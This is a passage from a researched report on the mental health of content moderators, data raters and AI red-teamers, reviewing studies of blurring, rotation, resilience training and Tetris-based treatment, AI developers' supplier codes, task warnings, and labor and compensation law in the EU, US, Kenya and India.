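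Early tests of showing moderators grayscale or blurred images gave mixed results. Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan (2019) had working moderators review ordinary images for two weeks and altered ones for the next two. Positive feelings rose among the 76 who switched to grayscale and fell among the 37 who switched to blurred images, which they found frustrating. Neither change affected negative feelings. The moderators knew what had changed, so some may have felt better because they expected to. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) found that people playing the part of moderators felt better after viewing images whose blur they could adjust with a slider than after viewing ordinary images, but a fixed blur gave no such benefit.

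Psychologists at Flinders University in Australia published a more careful evaluation in 2026. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 309 American online workers to see the same 32 images unaltered, in grayscale or blurred. Twenty-four of the images showed disturbing content such as dead bodies, torture and animal cruelty. The participants decided whether each image broke Facebook's rules. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind.

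The task made people more anxious and lowered their mood, and neither blurring the images nor showing them in grayscale reduced these effects or made intrusive memories less frequent. People who saw blurred images had 42% more intrusive memories than people who saw unaltered ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% fewer to 112% more. Chance could explain the increase, but a large benefit from blurring is unlikely. The result for grayscale is less certain, because its interval runs from 25% fewer to 69% more.

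The researchers suspect that people imagined the details they could not see, and participants in the blur group reported putting "a lot" of effort into doing so. An imagined injury may be as upsetting as a visible one, but the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. Grayscale was chosen by 59 and a blur by 51. The other 255 kept the ordinary images, half of them because they wanted to judge accurately. Again, mood, anxiety and the number of intrusive memories were about the same across the groups. Those who chose an altered format found these memories somewhat more distressing, probably because sensitive people were more likely to choose one.

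Yet the people who had chosen altered images believed that altering them had helped. They rated its usefulness for reducing the impact at 2.95 out of 4, compared with 1.73 among those who kept the ordinary images. An employer that relied only on such ratings would have concluded that the tool worked.

The altered images did not seem to reduce accuracy, but this finding is weak. The researchers scored accuracy on 14 images that nearly everyone had judged the same way in earlier tests, and they excluded participants who got more than three of these wrong. The measure left out disputed cases, where moderators most need the details.

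The experiments lasted about 35 minutes and used still pictures, and few participants had worked as moderators. The blur was fairly light so that people could tell what they were looking at. A heavier blur might protect moderators better but would hide the evidence they need. According to NIOSH, the best engineering controls need little action from the worker and do not interfere with the job. A blur that moderators must lift before deciding meets neither condition. The slider is still more promising than a fixed setting because it gives people control over each image.

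Moderators have worked out similar methods themselves. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which moderators described shrinking the picture and turning off the sound, because recordings affected them much more with the sound on. These reports are plausible but no better as evidence than the favorable opinions of blurring. Muting is useless to someone who has to transcribe sexual conversations with a voice chatbot, and none of these tools does much for a red-teamer who reads text.

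### Shorter hours and rotation

Employers can limit how long people spend on disturbing material or move them between queues. In Spence and DeMarco's survey of moderators at one company, distress was clearly higher only among those who saw distressing material every day. If exposure caused this difference, giving moderators whole days without such material would probably help more than slightly shortening their daily sessions.

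A firm with 100 moderators might have 20 of them handle all the disturbing material five days a week. If it instead gave everyone one such day a week, then based on the survey's averages, distress would fall by 4.2 points for those 20 and rise by 0.4 points for the other 80. The firm's average would drop by about half a point. But rotation would expose 80 people who had been largely spared, and some of them might react badly.

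This calculation assumes that people exposed daily differ from the rest only in their exposure, which is doubtful. It also does not show whether a daily limit of two hours is safer than one of four, and neither do the studies of moderators. Limits are still a reasonable precaution if the quota is reduced along with the hours. Otherwise, people will see the same number of disturbing items in less time.

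### Training moderators to cope

Resilience training tries to change how people respond to the material rather than the material itself. The outsourcing company TaskUs offers its moderators such a program during paid working time. Coaches and mental health professionals lead exercises, role plays and games on topics such as calming the nervous system, teamwork and self-talk. An earlier version seemed to stop burnout and secondary traumatic stress from worsening between the second week and the third month of employment.

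*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the second version with 311 moderators, nearly all in Southeast Asia and India. All six researchers worked for TaskUs, and the study had no control group. The company surveyed staff every six months for 18 months. The table covers the 131 people who had results at all three stages of employment.

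| Measure | 0–3 months in the job | 11–16 months in the job | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10–50) | 20.2 | 21.2 | No |
| Burnout (10–50) | 16.9 | 18.0 | Yes |
| Satisfaction from helping others (10–50) | 45.2 | 43.6 | Yes |
| Resilience (0–40) | 35.7 | 34.9 | Yes |

All four measures got slightly worse, though the averages remained in or near the healthy range. The change in secondary traumatic stress could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published results, runs from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 2.7. That rules out a large average increase among the people who stayed in the study.

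It is much less clear that the training was responsible. The surveys ran over 18 months, but the researchers followed each of these 131 people for only about 11. The other 180 had left the company, joined too late for a third survey or not answered it, and Savio and colleagues could not tell which. The published averages imply that these 180 started with more secondary traumatic stress than the 131, at about 21.8 points compared with 20.2. The sample also included only people with a result after at least five months in the job, so it missed anyone who quit before then.

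Average general stress rose from 12.0 to 15.1 on a 40-point scale, moving from the low range to the moderate range. TaskUs added the stress questionnaire late, so nobody completed it at both the first and last stages. The finding that stress did not change significantly therefore applies only to shorter intervals, and part of the rise may be due to different people answering at each stage.

Savio and colleagues had no control group and instead compared their moderators with those in earlier studies, who were generally more distressed. But TaskUs screens applicants for psychological traits before hiring them. *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener* found that such a test predicted moderators' later burnout and secondary traumatic stress. The 311 moderators already averaged 35.5 points for resilience in their first three months, well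 above the 28.9 reported for ambulance staff. A company that hires people who cope well will have healthier staff than its competitors even if its training has no effect.

Savio and colleagues argue that denying moderators a program that protects them would be unethical. This assumes that the program works, which a trial would test. A company that introduces training one site at a time could compare early sites with later ones without permanently withholding it from anyone. Savio and colleagues suggest comparing different programs and acknowledge that their study cannot prove cause and effect. TaskUs was less careful in its publicity, describing the stable scores as "proving" that such programs work.

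Evidence on resilience training in other jobs is mixed. *Resilience Training Programs in Organizational Contexts*, a review of workplace studies, found a significant gain in resilience in 17 of 27 studies and some improvement in mental health in 14 of 26. Gains may also fade. *Comparison of Online Resilience and Psychological Safety Courses* describes a course for police, firefighters and other emergency workers that improved resilience at first, but part of the gain was lost after three months. Only 854 of the original 5,598 people answered the three-month survey.

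A trial has tested cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts, with moderators. Its registry entry, *Congitive [sic] Behavioral Therapy Workshop for Content Moderators*, lists 12 participants and four group sessions in 2024. This approach fits the finding that moderators with many negative thoughts had the worst symptoms, but a trial this small could detect only a very large benefit.

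### Safeguards borrowed from other professions

Red-teamers have to think like the attacker, a problem that training for moderators does not address. Pendse and colleagues looked for safeguards in four professions whose work resembles part of red-teaming.

Red-teamers could borrow two practices from actors, de-roling and debriefing. An actor might de-role by leaving the stage area or thinking of the character as another person. Red-teamers who work at home could use a separate computer profile, alias or chat program for attacks and close it when they finish. Debriefing means talking with others about how the role felt. A red team would discuss how it felt to succeed at an attack as well as how the attack worked, so that members learn that others feel guilty or disgusted too.

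These practices seem even more relevant to chat operators. Michael Geoffrey Asia switched among several personas with no routine for getting out of character. A few minutes of de-roling might have helped, though probably not much if he still had to hide the job from his wife.

Varying the caseload is a measure borrowed from therapists. Research on social workers suggests that a mixture of cases protects against the feeling that the work is repetitive and achieves nothing. Managers could likewise assign red-teamers to different kinds of projects. This reduces exposure only if some of the projects are harmless, because someone who moves from material about child abuse to material about torture gets more variety but no break from disturbing content.

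To catch early signs of trauma, conflict photographers write down how stress usually affects their behavior, emotions, beliefs and body, then cut back when they notice those changes. One photographer might drink more or miss deadlines, while another might feel sick or start to doubt the purpose of journalism. Some also use small rituals before opening disturbing files, such as imagining putting on a raincoat or sitting behind bulletproof glass.

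Self-monitoring helps only people who can act on what they notice. A freelance photographer may be able to put the files away, but a rater who would lose pay by stopping cannot easily do so. Self-monitoring is also likely to miss slow changes. Moderators who gradually became more distrustful did not always recognize this in themselves, and a colleague might have noticed sooner.

Pendse and colleagues suggest two measures borrowed from content moderation, peer support and regular news about what the work has achieved. They also suggest showing red-teamers pleasant and inventive things people make with AI. But in a related experiment described by Savio and colleagues, moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, and those with at least two years' experience reported more stress. The researchers thought these moderators were too worn down for cheerful pictures to help.

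Pendse and colleagues did not test any of these safeguards on red-teamers. The Korean study ended with a meditation break and a debriefing, but the researchers did not measure distress again afterward. To show that the debriefing helped, they would also have needed a comparison group without one.

De-roling is cheap and unlikely to do harm, so employers can offer it without waiting for a trial. They have more reason to wait for one before replacing shorter sessions or the right to refuse a subject with de-roling.

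### Counselors and colleagues

Counseling is the most familiar form of support, but the evidence on how well it works for moderators is hard to interpret. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey by Spence's group in which moderators with access to mental health services were less distressed than those without, but those who used the services were no better off than those who did not. Counseling may still help, because people usually see a counselor when they feel bad, so even an effective service could have clients who are as distressed as everyone else. Access to services may also not explain the lower distress, because companies that offer counseling may be better employers in other ways.

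Many moderators avoid counselors. Some fear upsetting the counselor with what they have seen, and some want to leave work at work. Others, like the African moderators who found their wellness programs unhelpful, suspect that the counselor will report to their manager. Pendse and colleagues therefore recommend counselors independent of the employer, clear rules on confidentiality, and writing exercises for people who do not want to describe the material aloud.

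Talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress in the same survey. Colleagues know the work, so a moderator does not have to explain it. But distressed people may also withdraw from others, which would produce the same association even if the conversations did not help.

Pendse and colleagues propose paying current and former red-teamers to support their peers, and creating groups with members from different companies. They think NDAs may stop people from discussing the weaknesses they find but not how they feel about the work. A contractor's staff would need to check this before relying on it. Peer supporters also need some training, because a colleague who describes a terrible image in detail partly exposes the listener to it.

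### Treating intrusive memories

Treatment starts after the harm, but researchers have tested one treatment for intrusive memories more rigorously than any of the measures above. It relies on these memories being mostly visual. Picturing a scene and imagining a shape turning seem to draw on the same limited mental capacity, so doing one interferes with the other.

In the procedure described in *A guided single session intervention to reduce intrusive memories of work-related trauma*, the patient briefly recalls the moment that keeps coming back, then plays Tetris for about 20 minutes while imagining how each approaching block will look when rotated. The patient does not have to describe the trauma at length, which could suit moderators who worry about upsetting a counselor. According to *A summary review of the development of using a brief imagery-competing task*, the game is not expected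 to work by itself. Tasks that involve words instead of pictures usually do not help, and in some experiments they made intrusive memories more frequent.

The latest trial, *A brief, digital, imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories*, involved 99 British healthcare workers with trauma from the COVID-19 pandemic. All had at least three intrusive memories in the week before screening. The researchers randomly assigned 40 to the treatment, 39 to listening to music and 20 to their usual care. In the fourth week, the median number of intrusive memories was 0.5 in the treatment group and 5 in each of the other groups. The benefit lasted for the 24 weeks of the study, and symptoms of PTSD also fell.

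An earlier trial with 144 healthcare workers had similar results. Five weeks after a guided session, the treated group had a median of one intrusive memory a week, compared with five in the control group. UKRI's *Tetris gameplay reduces traumatic flashbacks for health workers*, an announcement from the British research funder, adds that 70% of treated participants in the later trial had no intrusive memories after six months. That figure is hard to judge without the same figure for the other groups, but that trial's difference at four weeks is large and comes from a randomized comparison.

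Like these patients, moderators have unwanted images from their work. But they may respond less well, because the procedure targets a particular image and moderators get new ones every day. The British trial took place after the worst of the pandemic, whereas a treated moderator would return to the same queue the next morning. Moderators might need the treatment regularly, and the trials of hospital staff do not show whether it would keep working under those conditions.

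The treatment may still be useful for people who work with text, since the Kenyan labeler's visions came from a written passage. But it has no obvious use against distrust, exhaustion or loneliness. A red-teamer who feels guilty about inventing a cruel scene might picture it less often after treatment but still regret writing it.

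## What AI developers and their contractors do

Moderators, raters and red-teamers can rarely arrange safeguards for themselves. The AI developer decides what material the work involves, a contractor or online platform usually controls the pay and hours, and whoever writes a task decides how clearly to warn people about it. Developers have begun to publish rules for this work, but most of these rules apply to other companies.

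### OpenAI's advice and its supplier code

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalized groups. It calls mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent "crucial."

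The paper does not explain how OpenAI provides any of these. It gives detailed advice on choosing red-teamers, giving them access to a model, writing their instructions and recording what they find. The suggested instructions cover the model's abilities, its existing safeguards and the risks to test, but not what to do if a subject becomes too upsetting. OpenAI may well have offered support that the paper leaves out, but another company could follow all of the paper's advice and do nothing for its red-teamers' health.

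In 2023 OpenAI advertised for outside experts to join its Red Teaming Network, which it could call on to test models. It promised to pay them for their time on projects and listed child safety among the possible subjects, but did not mention mental health support or a right to decline a subject. Some members might work only five to ten hours a year, so they may need less help than a full-time rater. Still, 45 minutes was enough to distress the Korean participants who attacked chatbots about their own universities.

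OpenAI's rules for suppliers are much more specific. One section of its Supplier Code of Conduct, updated on October 15, 2026, covers labeling, moderation, model evaluation, red-teaming and feedback for RLHF. Suppliers must tell applicants about psychologically unsafe work during recruitment. They must also give workers notice of such tasks, train them, schedule regular breaks, and rotate tasks or limit exposure. Workers must be able to pause or decline a task without retaliation, and suppliers may not use quotas or monitoring to discourage breaks.

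This is a clear change from 2021, when OpenAI, by its own account, left pay and mental health care to Sama. But the code doesn't limit daily exposure. The closest it comes is a general limit of 60 working hours a week, except in emergencies. Suppliers must provide confidential mental health support only "where needed," and they appear to decide when that is.

OpenAI protects workers from losing "legally owed pay" when they decline a task, but a rater paid by the task may have no legal claim to payment for a task they turn down. Such a rater may be unable to afford to decline, even if they would not be punished for it.

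### Google's standards and Anthropic's contracts

Google has published firmer numbers in its wellness standards for suppliers, but it wrote those standards for content moderators. The table compares the April 2024 version with OpenAI's code.

| Safeguard | OpenAI's supplier code | Google's wellness standards |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before hiring | Disclose psychologically unsafe work | Describe the work in the job advertisement and give examples at interview |
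| Daily exposure | Rotation or limits, with no figure | No more than five hours |
| Counseling | Confidential support "where needed" | Individual sessions of at least 45 minutes, available every shift |
| Refusing the work | Pause or decline without retaliation | Ask for other work and get an acknowledgment within one business day |
| After leaving | No requirement | At least six months of support |

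Google also expects suppliers to pay moderators for a full shift when they reach the five-hour limit. The limit is loose, since the international moderators studied by Gauthier and colleagues averaged three hours a day on potentially distressing material. But it would have shortened the eight-hour days Michael Geoffrey Asia spent annotating pornography.

Google periodically reviews suppliers' compliance with the standards but makes suppliers "solely responsible" for running the work safely. Suppliers also decide whether the standards apply to people other than content moderators, so it is unclear whether they cover raters. Of the raters on GlobalLogic's Google projects, Sawyer had no warning of distressing tasks, and another needed permission to close them. Their accounts describe breaches if the standards cover raters. Otherwise, people who read graphic material for Google can miss its best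 protections because of their job title.

Anthropic leaves most of the detail to its contracts. Its *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has two sentences on crowdworkers, in which Anthropic promises to use only platforms that share its belief in fair pay, work safely and follow its wellness standards. The card has 27 pages on the welfare of the model, an unsurprising imbalance given that a system card exists to describe a model. It gives no figure for how many hours of disturbing material Anthropic considers safe for a rater.

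The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models quotes the contract that applied to an earlier generation of Claude. It required crowd work vendors to meet Anthropic's "minimum expectations" for wellbeing but only to "consider implementing" its best practices. The center gave Anthropic a zero on disclosure of how it treats data workers because the company had not revealed their pay, though it noted that Anthropic had provided significant information about labor protections. Because the score measures only disclosure, the workers may still have had good conditions, as Anthropic's crowdworkers apparently did in 2022, when they reported little distress.

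Other companies have revealed part of their approach outside supplier codes. Meta told Equidem that its contractors must have trained practitioners on site around the clock, which would help a moderator in an office more than a rater at home. A Microsoft researcher co-wrote *When Testing AI Tests Us*, which treats red-teamers' unmet mental health needs as a critical workplace safety concern, but the paper does not commit Microsoft to anything. Some xAI employees reportedly had to sign a waiver that warned them of possible trauma but did not reduce their exposure.

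### Rules for buying data work

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil society groups, has worked with DeepMind on guidelines for researchers who buy data work. Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* describes two policies DeepMind adopted. DeepMind's teams may not reject large numbers of tasks at once without a reason, and they must pay workers for their time unless there is clear evidence of fraud. DeepMind also uses vendors only in regions where workers receive cash instead of gift cards or vouchers.

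These rules concern money, but they could also protect mental health. A mass rejection can cost workers their wages and lower their ratings, which makes it harder to get more work. Workers who do not fear this can more easily slow down or stop. A guide hosted by the Partnership on AI gives buyers criteria for choosing a service provider, including its labor standards, benefits and base wage. A buyer who applied them would at least have to ask about working conditions before comparing prices.

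### How task designers decide whether to warn people

*The Problems with Proxies* (2024), based on interviews with 52 people who post tasks on online platforms, argues that they probably have the most influence in the system, because platforms depend on them for profits and workers depend on them for employment. *Locating Risk* calls them task designers and examines how they warn workers about disturbing content. Its researchers interviewed 23 designers, 16 from industry and seven from universities, and all but one worked in the United States.

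The designers mostly guessed how much workers could tolerate, without a common standard or direct advice from workers. One assumed that using the internet had hardened crowdworkers, who were "not getting new revelations about how the internet works." Another reviewed the material with colleagues to agree on a limit. A third considered what proportion of the items was negative before deciding whether the task needed a warning.

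They also disagreed about what counts as a warning. Some named hate speech and explained why it might upset people, or mentioned possible reactions such as fear and depression. One thought an honest description of the task was enough. Another sometimes relied on keywords such as "toxicity." A worker moving between tasks could therefore see a detailed warning, a vague one or none for similar material.

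Many designers feared that a clear warning would put people off or influence their answers. One of them decided against using a filter on the platform Prolific that recruits only workers who have agreed to sensitive tasks. The study needed the raw reactions of people who were sensitive "to a particular extent," and the filter would have excluded them.

The fear that warnings will spoil the data may be misplaced. Another designer got more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly, and thought the workers might have disengaged because the questions upset them. That was only an impression, and the interviews can't show whether warnings improve or worsen answers. An experiment could settle this fairly easily by randomly assigning workers a detailed or a general warning.

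Designers often learned about harm late, if at all. One was astonished when a worker wrote that a task had given him PTSD. Another had stopped asking for feedback, believing workers exaggerated their complaints. On one platform, people who quit a task early never saw the feedback form, so the designer heard only from those who finished. Another designer solved this problem by showing a survey whenever someone tried to leave.

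Employers rarely checked any of this. One designer's company had a quality department that reviewed every task before release, but this seemed unusual. Another designer's company had guidelines on informing workers but no penalty for ignoring them. The academics said their ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules for research on human subjects. Since the designers were describing their own conduct to researchers interested in worker welfare, practice may be worse than they reported.

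### Why workers accept tasks that upset them

In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) also consulted workers. They held separate sessions with 11 crowdworkers, 15 task designers and three platform representatives, showed them sample warnings and filters, and asked how to improve them. Most participants came through referrals, and Qian also led the earlier interviews, so the two studies are not independent. This one is still useful because workers could explain what they did after reading a warning.

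One problem was that "sensitive" meant different things to different people. One designer took it to mean private information about workers, while another thought of Netflix's notices about nudity, violence and drugs. A third very rarely read the platform's definition. One worker had come across an upsetting task that its designer apparently hadn't considered sensitive. Prolific lets designers mark a study as sensitive and add keywords, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk lets them restrict a task to adults who have qualified for such content, but the platforms have no standard form.

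Workers also cannot always predict their own reactions. One learned from a task showing a violent fight that they never wanted to see anyone injured again. Asking this worker what they could tolerate when they first joined would have been too early to help. Platform representatives doubted that they could keep all unwanted material from people who opted out, and one said that asking workers to opt in gives a company "some cover," though a worker may understand the same question as a promise of protection.

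Even a precise warning can make exposure sound less likely than it is. One platform representative suggested telling workers that their chance of seeing a type of harmful content was 1 in 100. If that means one item in every 100, and the items arrive at random, a worker who handles 50 items a day has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one on a given day and about a 92% chance over five days.

Many workers need the money. One said that plenty of colleagues did not care whether a task was sensitive and "just want to do it and collect their money." Another became distressed partway through a task but felt there was "no option than to complete it." One designer in the earlier interviews told workers they could leave at any time without harming themselves, then explained that they would lose their pay if they left.

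When workers are paid only for finished tasks, stopping costs them more as the task goes on. If a half-hour task pays $6, someone who leaves after five minutes gives up $1 worth of work, and someone who leaves after 25 minutes gives up $5. A worker who reaches the worst passage near the end therefore has the strongest financial reason to continue. Several workers wanted partial pay in such cases, and one designer agreed because unfinished work could still be useful.

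One worker earned $12.50 an hour for this type of work, and several thought $30 to $50 would be fair. Some designers objected that a higher rate would tempt people to ignore the warning, and one suggested paying more without advertising it. Their concern is reasonable, but it also gives the people who pay a convenient reason to keep rates low. Partial pay largely avoids the problem because workers lose less money if they stop, and the task is no more attractive to start.

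Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, recommends telling data workers in advance what a task involves and letting them move to less toxic projects. An employer with many projects can offer such a move, but a researcher who posts one task on Mechanical Turk usually can't, so a worker there has to choose between the disturbing task and the other tasks available on the platform that day.

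### One protocol, step by step

Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, give an unusually full account of how a developer looked after its red-teamers. Google researchers and their partners worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. Students tried to make image generators produce harmful pictures, preferably from innocent-sounding requests. In all, 524 people submitted 26,139 examples. The project protected them as follows:

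1. Each university agreed to recruit up to 200 adult students and up to 15 faculty members to supervise them. Before recruitment, the organizers explained that anyone could drop out at any time without consequences.
2. The researchers held online workshops on AI safety, with examples of each type of harm, and warned participants that they might see distressing images.
3. At the start of data collection, the organizers repeated that people could leave. They also held events on campus to demonstrate the software and practice writing requests.
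4. Participants received practical tips, such as working in short sessions, taking frequent breaks and talking to one another, along with a list of outside resources on vicarious trauma.
5. Over the 12 weeks of the project, supervisors gave students daily guidance and met the researchers every week to discuss the submissions and resolve problems.
6. In Punjab, the project also paid for a mental health counselor.

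About 39% of the students in Punjab used the counselor. Rastogi and colleagues take this as a sign of how important such support is. The figure does show that many students will use a counselor when one is available, but not why they went or whether it helped. Students at the other three universities had only the list of resources, so nobody knows how many of them would have used a counselor.

The software showed 12 pictures for every request. The 120 people who submitted examples in Punjab sent in 5,286 different requests, or about 44 each, so the average participant there must have seen nearly 530 pictures, plus those from any attempts they did not submit. Many of the pictures were probably harmless. The tips advised short sessions, but the protocol had no fixed limit on daily exposure.

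Students may also have been less free to leave in practice than on paper. Their supervisors were university teachers, and a student might hesitate to quit in front of a teacher. In India, students had weekly quotas and a fixed payment. In Ghana and Nigeria, the universities paid for each prompt and added incentives such as certificates or internet data. Both systems rewarded students for continuing. Paying per prompt also fits poorly with DeepMind's policy of paying data workers for their time, although the company may not have thought the policy applied to a partnership with universities.

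### Where responsibility and support stop

PLACES had a short chain of responsibility, from the researchers to a university to its students. Commercial work often involves more intermediaries. Technology companies buy data work through long chains of suppliers and platforms, according to the Communications Workers of America, so the company that writes a welfare policy may never deal with the workers the policy is meant to protect.

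Developers try to protect subcontracted workers by passing their rules down. OpenAI expects its suppliers' relevant subcontractors to adopt its code of conduct or an equivalent. Scale AI's *Scale Business Partners Code of Conduct* requires the companies that work for Scale to provide safe conditions and treat workers with dignity. But a subcontractor paid a fixed price per item must cover breaks and counseling out of its own margin, which gives it a reason to provide as little as the code allows.

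OpenAI can inspect suppliers' records and take part in audits, but it does not promise in the code to publish the results, so outsiders have to judge conditions for themselves. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers, assessed 16 online work platforms, including Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Remotasks. It found notable improvements but concluded that platforms were still far from ensuring basic standards of pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. In a separate report on the contractor Appen, Fairwork (2025) says that labor protections in the Philippines often fail to address living wages, job strain and job security. These assessments mostly cover fair work in general, so a platform could improve its rating without limiting anyone's exposure to violent material.

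Support is particularly weak when a contract ends. When Sama stopped its work for OpenAI eight months early, the labelers lost the job and whatever support came with it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes Richard Mathenge, one of the workers who petitioned Kenya's parliament, as saying they were "left without an income" while dealing with serious trauma. Sama offered another petitioner, Alex Kairu, a job labeling images of cars, which took him away from the disturbing text. But his mental health was already deteriorating, and he wished someone had asked how he was.

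The petitioners also said they received no psychosocial support during the project, according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*. This contradicts Sama's account and goes further than the four labelers Perrigo interviewed, who complained that counseling was rare and unhelpful. By both groups' accounts, whatever support Sama offered was not enough. Google's requirement of six months' support after leaving would have addressed Kairu's complaint. OpenAI's 2026 code still has no similar requirement.

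NDAs can also cut workers off from informal help. Moderators in Africa said theirs barred them from discussing their work even with friends and family. OpenAI told applicants to its Red Teaming Network that they would work under an NDA and that projects might stay confidential indefinitely. It also said members could discuss red-teaming with one another, so they would have at least some colleagues who understood the work. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement whether a red-teamer could describe a disturbing conversation to a therapist or partner. The agreement may allow this, but people who are unsure may keep quiet.

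OpenAI's supplier code says suppliers must not prevent workers from reporting concerns to OpenAI or a government authority, and workers can report anonymously. The code does not mention permission to talk to a doctor or a friend, though a rater who can't sleep after reading about a suicide needs it. A developer could add a sentence to its standard NDA that allows these conversations.

Direct employees usually have more support than contract workers. All 67 content workers in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, most of them full-time employees, could get professional help. In the union's survey of American data workers, most of them hired through contractors, 62% said their employer offered no mental health support. The true gap is probably smaller, because Zhang and colleagues recruited through companies, and those willing to circulate such a survey may treat their staff better than most.

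Contract workers can also have less protection than the employees they work alongside. One worker in the same study could not attend the wellbeing sessions because they were a contractor. But *Organization Matters* reports that, according to red-teamers in China, a job at a technology company does not guarantee support either.

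## Legal protection and compensation

A supplier code is an agreement between an AI developer and its contractor, so a rater who never gets the promised breaks may have no right to enforce it. The law offers two other kinds of protection. Health and safety law obliges employers to prevent harm, and inspectors can act before anyone becomes ill. Compensation law provides money after harm occurs, through an insurance scheme or a lawsuit. Both mainly protect employees in the country where they work, but many raters are formally self-employed, and many moderators work in Africa or Asia on behalf of American companies.

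### What a worker has to prove

A worker can complain to a safety inspector without being ill, as long as an employer with a duty to protect the worker has left a serious hazard uncontrolled. Compensation requires more proof. Work-injury insurance normally pays whether or not the employer was at fault, but the payments are limited, and employees usually lose the right to sue their employer for the same injury. A negligence lawsuit can bring more money, but the worker must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care.

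| What the worker must show | Useful evidence | Who is likely to have difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, or another reason the company owed a duty | The contract, and facts about who controlled the work | Self-employed raters, and contractors' staff who want to sue the technology company |
| Exposure | Task logs and examples of the material | People who had to leave all records with the company |
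| Diagnosis | A clinician's report | People who cannot afford a clinician, or whose distress fits no diagnosis |
| Cause | Symptoms that began during the job and match its content | People with earlier trauma or illness |

Causation is often the hardest part of a claim to prove. Civil courts commonly ask whether the job more likely than not caused the illness, and studies of moderators cannot establish this for one person. In the small American study by Gauthier and colleagues, 26% of moderators and 15% of the comparison workers had probable PTSD. Even if moderation caused the whole difference, it would account for 11 of every 26 cases among moderators, or 42%, which is less than half.

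A person's symptoms can be better evidence that the job made them ill. For example, the Kenyan moderator developed a fear of dotted patterns, which points to a particular image. Depression rarely points to a particular image, so it is harder to link to the job, although more moderators screen positive for it than for PTSD.

### Risk assessment in the European Union

The EU's Framework Directive of 1989 gives employers a duty to protect workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work." OSHwiki explains that this duty includes mental health, although the provision does not mention it. Employers must assess risks, avoid those they can, and tackle the rest at the source. They must also give measures that protect the whole workforce priority over those aimed at individuals. A contractor that gives its moderators a counselor's phone number but never examines their quotas would therefore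 struggle to argue that it had met its duty.

OSHwiki's guidance on online content reviewers recommends regular screening with validated mental health scales, caps on time spent with toxic material, and permission to skip items without penalty. It also advises employers to keep counseling separate from performance reviews, continue it after the contract ends, and stop people from bypassing safeguards to earn more. The guidance sets no maximum number of hours and is not binding, but an inspector or a court could use it to judge what a careful employer would do.

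Self-employed reviewers have much less legal protection. EU safety law generally does not apply to them, so they are responsible for their own health and safety even if the client has introduced safeguards. They also cannot be sure that the authorities will recognize psychological harm as work-related when they claim social security.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, should help some of these workers. If the facts indicate that a platform controls a person's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also evaluate the risks that their automated monitoring and decision systems pose to workers' health, including psychosocial risks. This could apply to software that sends one rater many descriptions of abuse in a row, or to a timer that leaves no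 time to recover.

However, the evaluation covers the automated systems, not the material itself. The employer's general duty covers the material, but only for employees. A rater who is genuinely self-employed benefits from neither rule.

The directive also bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about a person's emotional or psychological state, so they could not scan raters' messages for signs of distress and move distressed raters to easier tasks. This could delay help for some people, but moderators who already suspect that counselors report to managers would have good reason to fear such software.

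The directive applies only to platform work done in the EU, so it does not cover a labeler in Nairobi, even if the client is European. According to OSHwiki, it is reasonable to assume that another directive, on corporate sustainability due diligence, would help such workers by requiring large companies to look for harm among their business partners. That requirement alone would not compensate an injured labeler.

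### ISO 45003 and national laws elsewhere

ISO 45003, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2021, gives employers guidance on managing psychosocial risk. It covers hazards in how work is organized, in relationships at work, and in the tasks and surroundings. The standard is voluntary and does not entitle workers to compensation, but their lawyers could cite it to show that an employer should have known about the risk.

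In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to remove recognized hazards likely to cause "death or serious physical harm." Nightmares and depression do not clearly fit that wording, and no federal standard covers exposure to disturbing content. Employers do not have to record a mental illness as work-related unless the employee volunteers a professional's opinion that it is, so official injury records probably miss many cases. The act does not cover independent contractors. The Labor Department's investigation of Scale AI concerned pay, and Gazetteer SF reports that the department dropped it in May 2025.

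Workers' compensation in the United States varies by state. In California, an employee seeking compensation for a psychiatric illness generally needs a diagnosis, six months in the job, and proof that events at work account for more than half of all causes combined. Florida generally does not compensate a mental injury without a physical one, except for emergency workers with PTSD. Moderators in San Francisco and Tampa who became ill from the same videos could therefore have very different rights.

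Kenya's 2007 safety act requires whoever runs a workplace to protect everyone working there, which helps moderators in an office more than chat operators at home. A separate act compensates employees for work injuries and generally prevents them from suing their employer for damages. The Kenyan moderators have based their main claims on constitutional rights instead.

In November 2025, India, where many moderators work, brought into force a new safety code that requires employers to keep workplaces free of hazards likely to cause injury or occupational disease. However, the list of diseases that qualify employees for compensation covers conditions caused by infections, poisons and dust, among others, but not PTSD. To qualify, an unlisted illness normally has to result from a specific accident, which is hard to show when the illness developed over thousands of videos. Indian law also recognizes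 gig and platform workers, but mainly offers them welfare schemes, not an employee's right to injury compensation.

### The new convention on platform work

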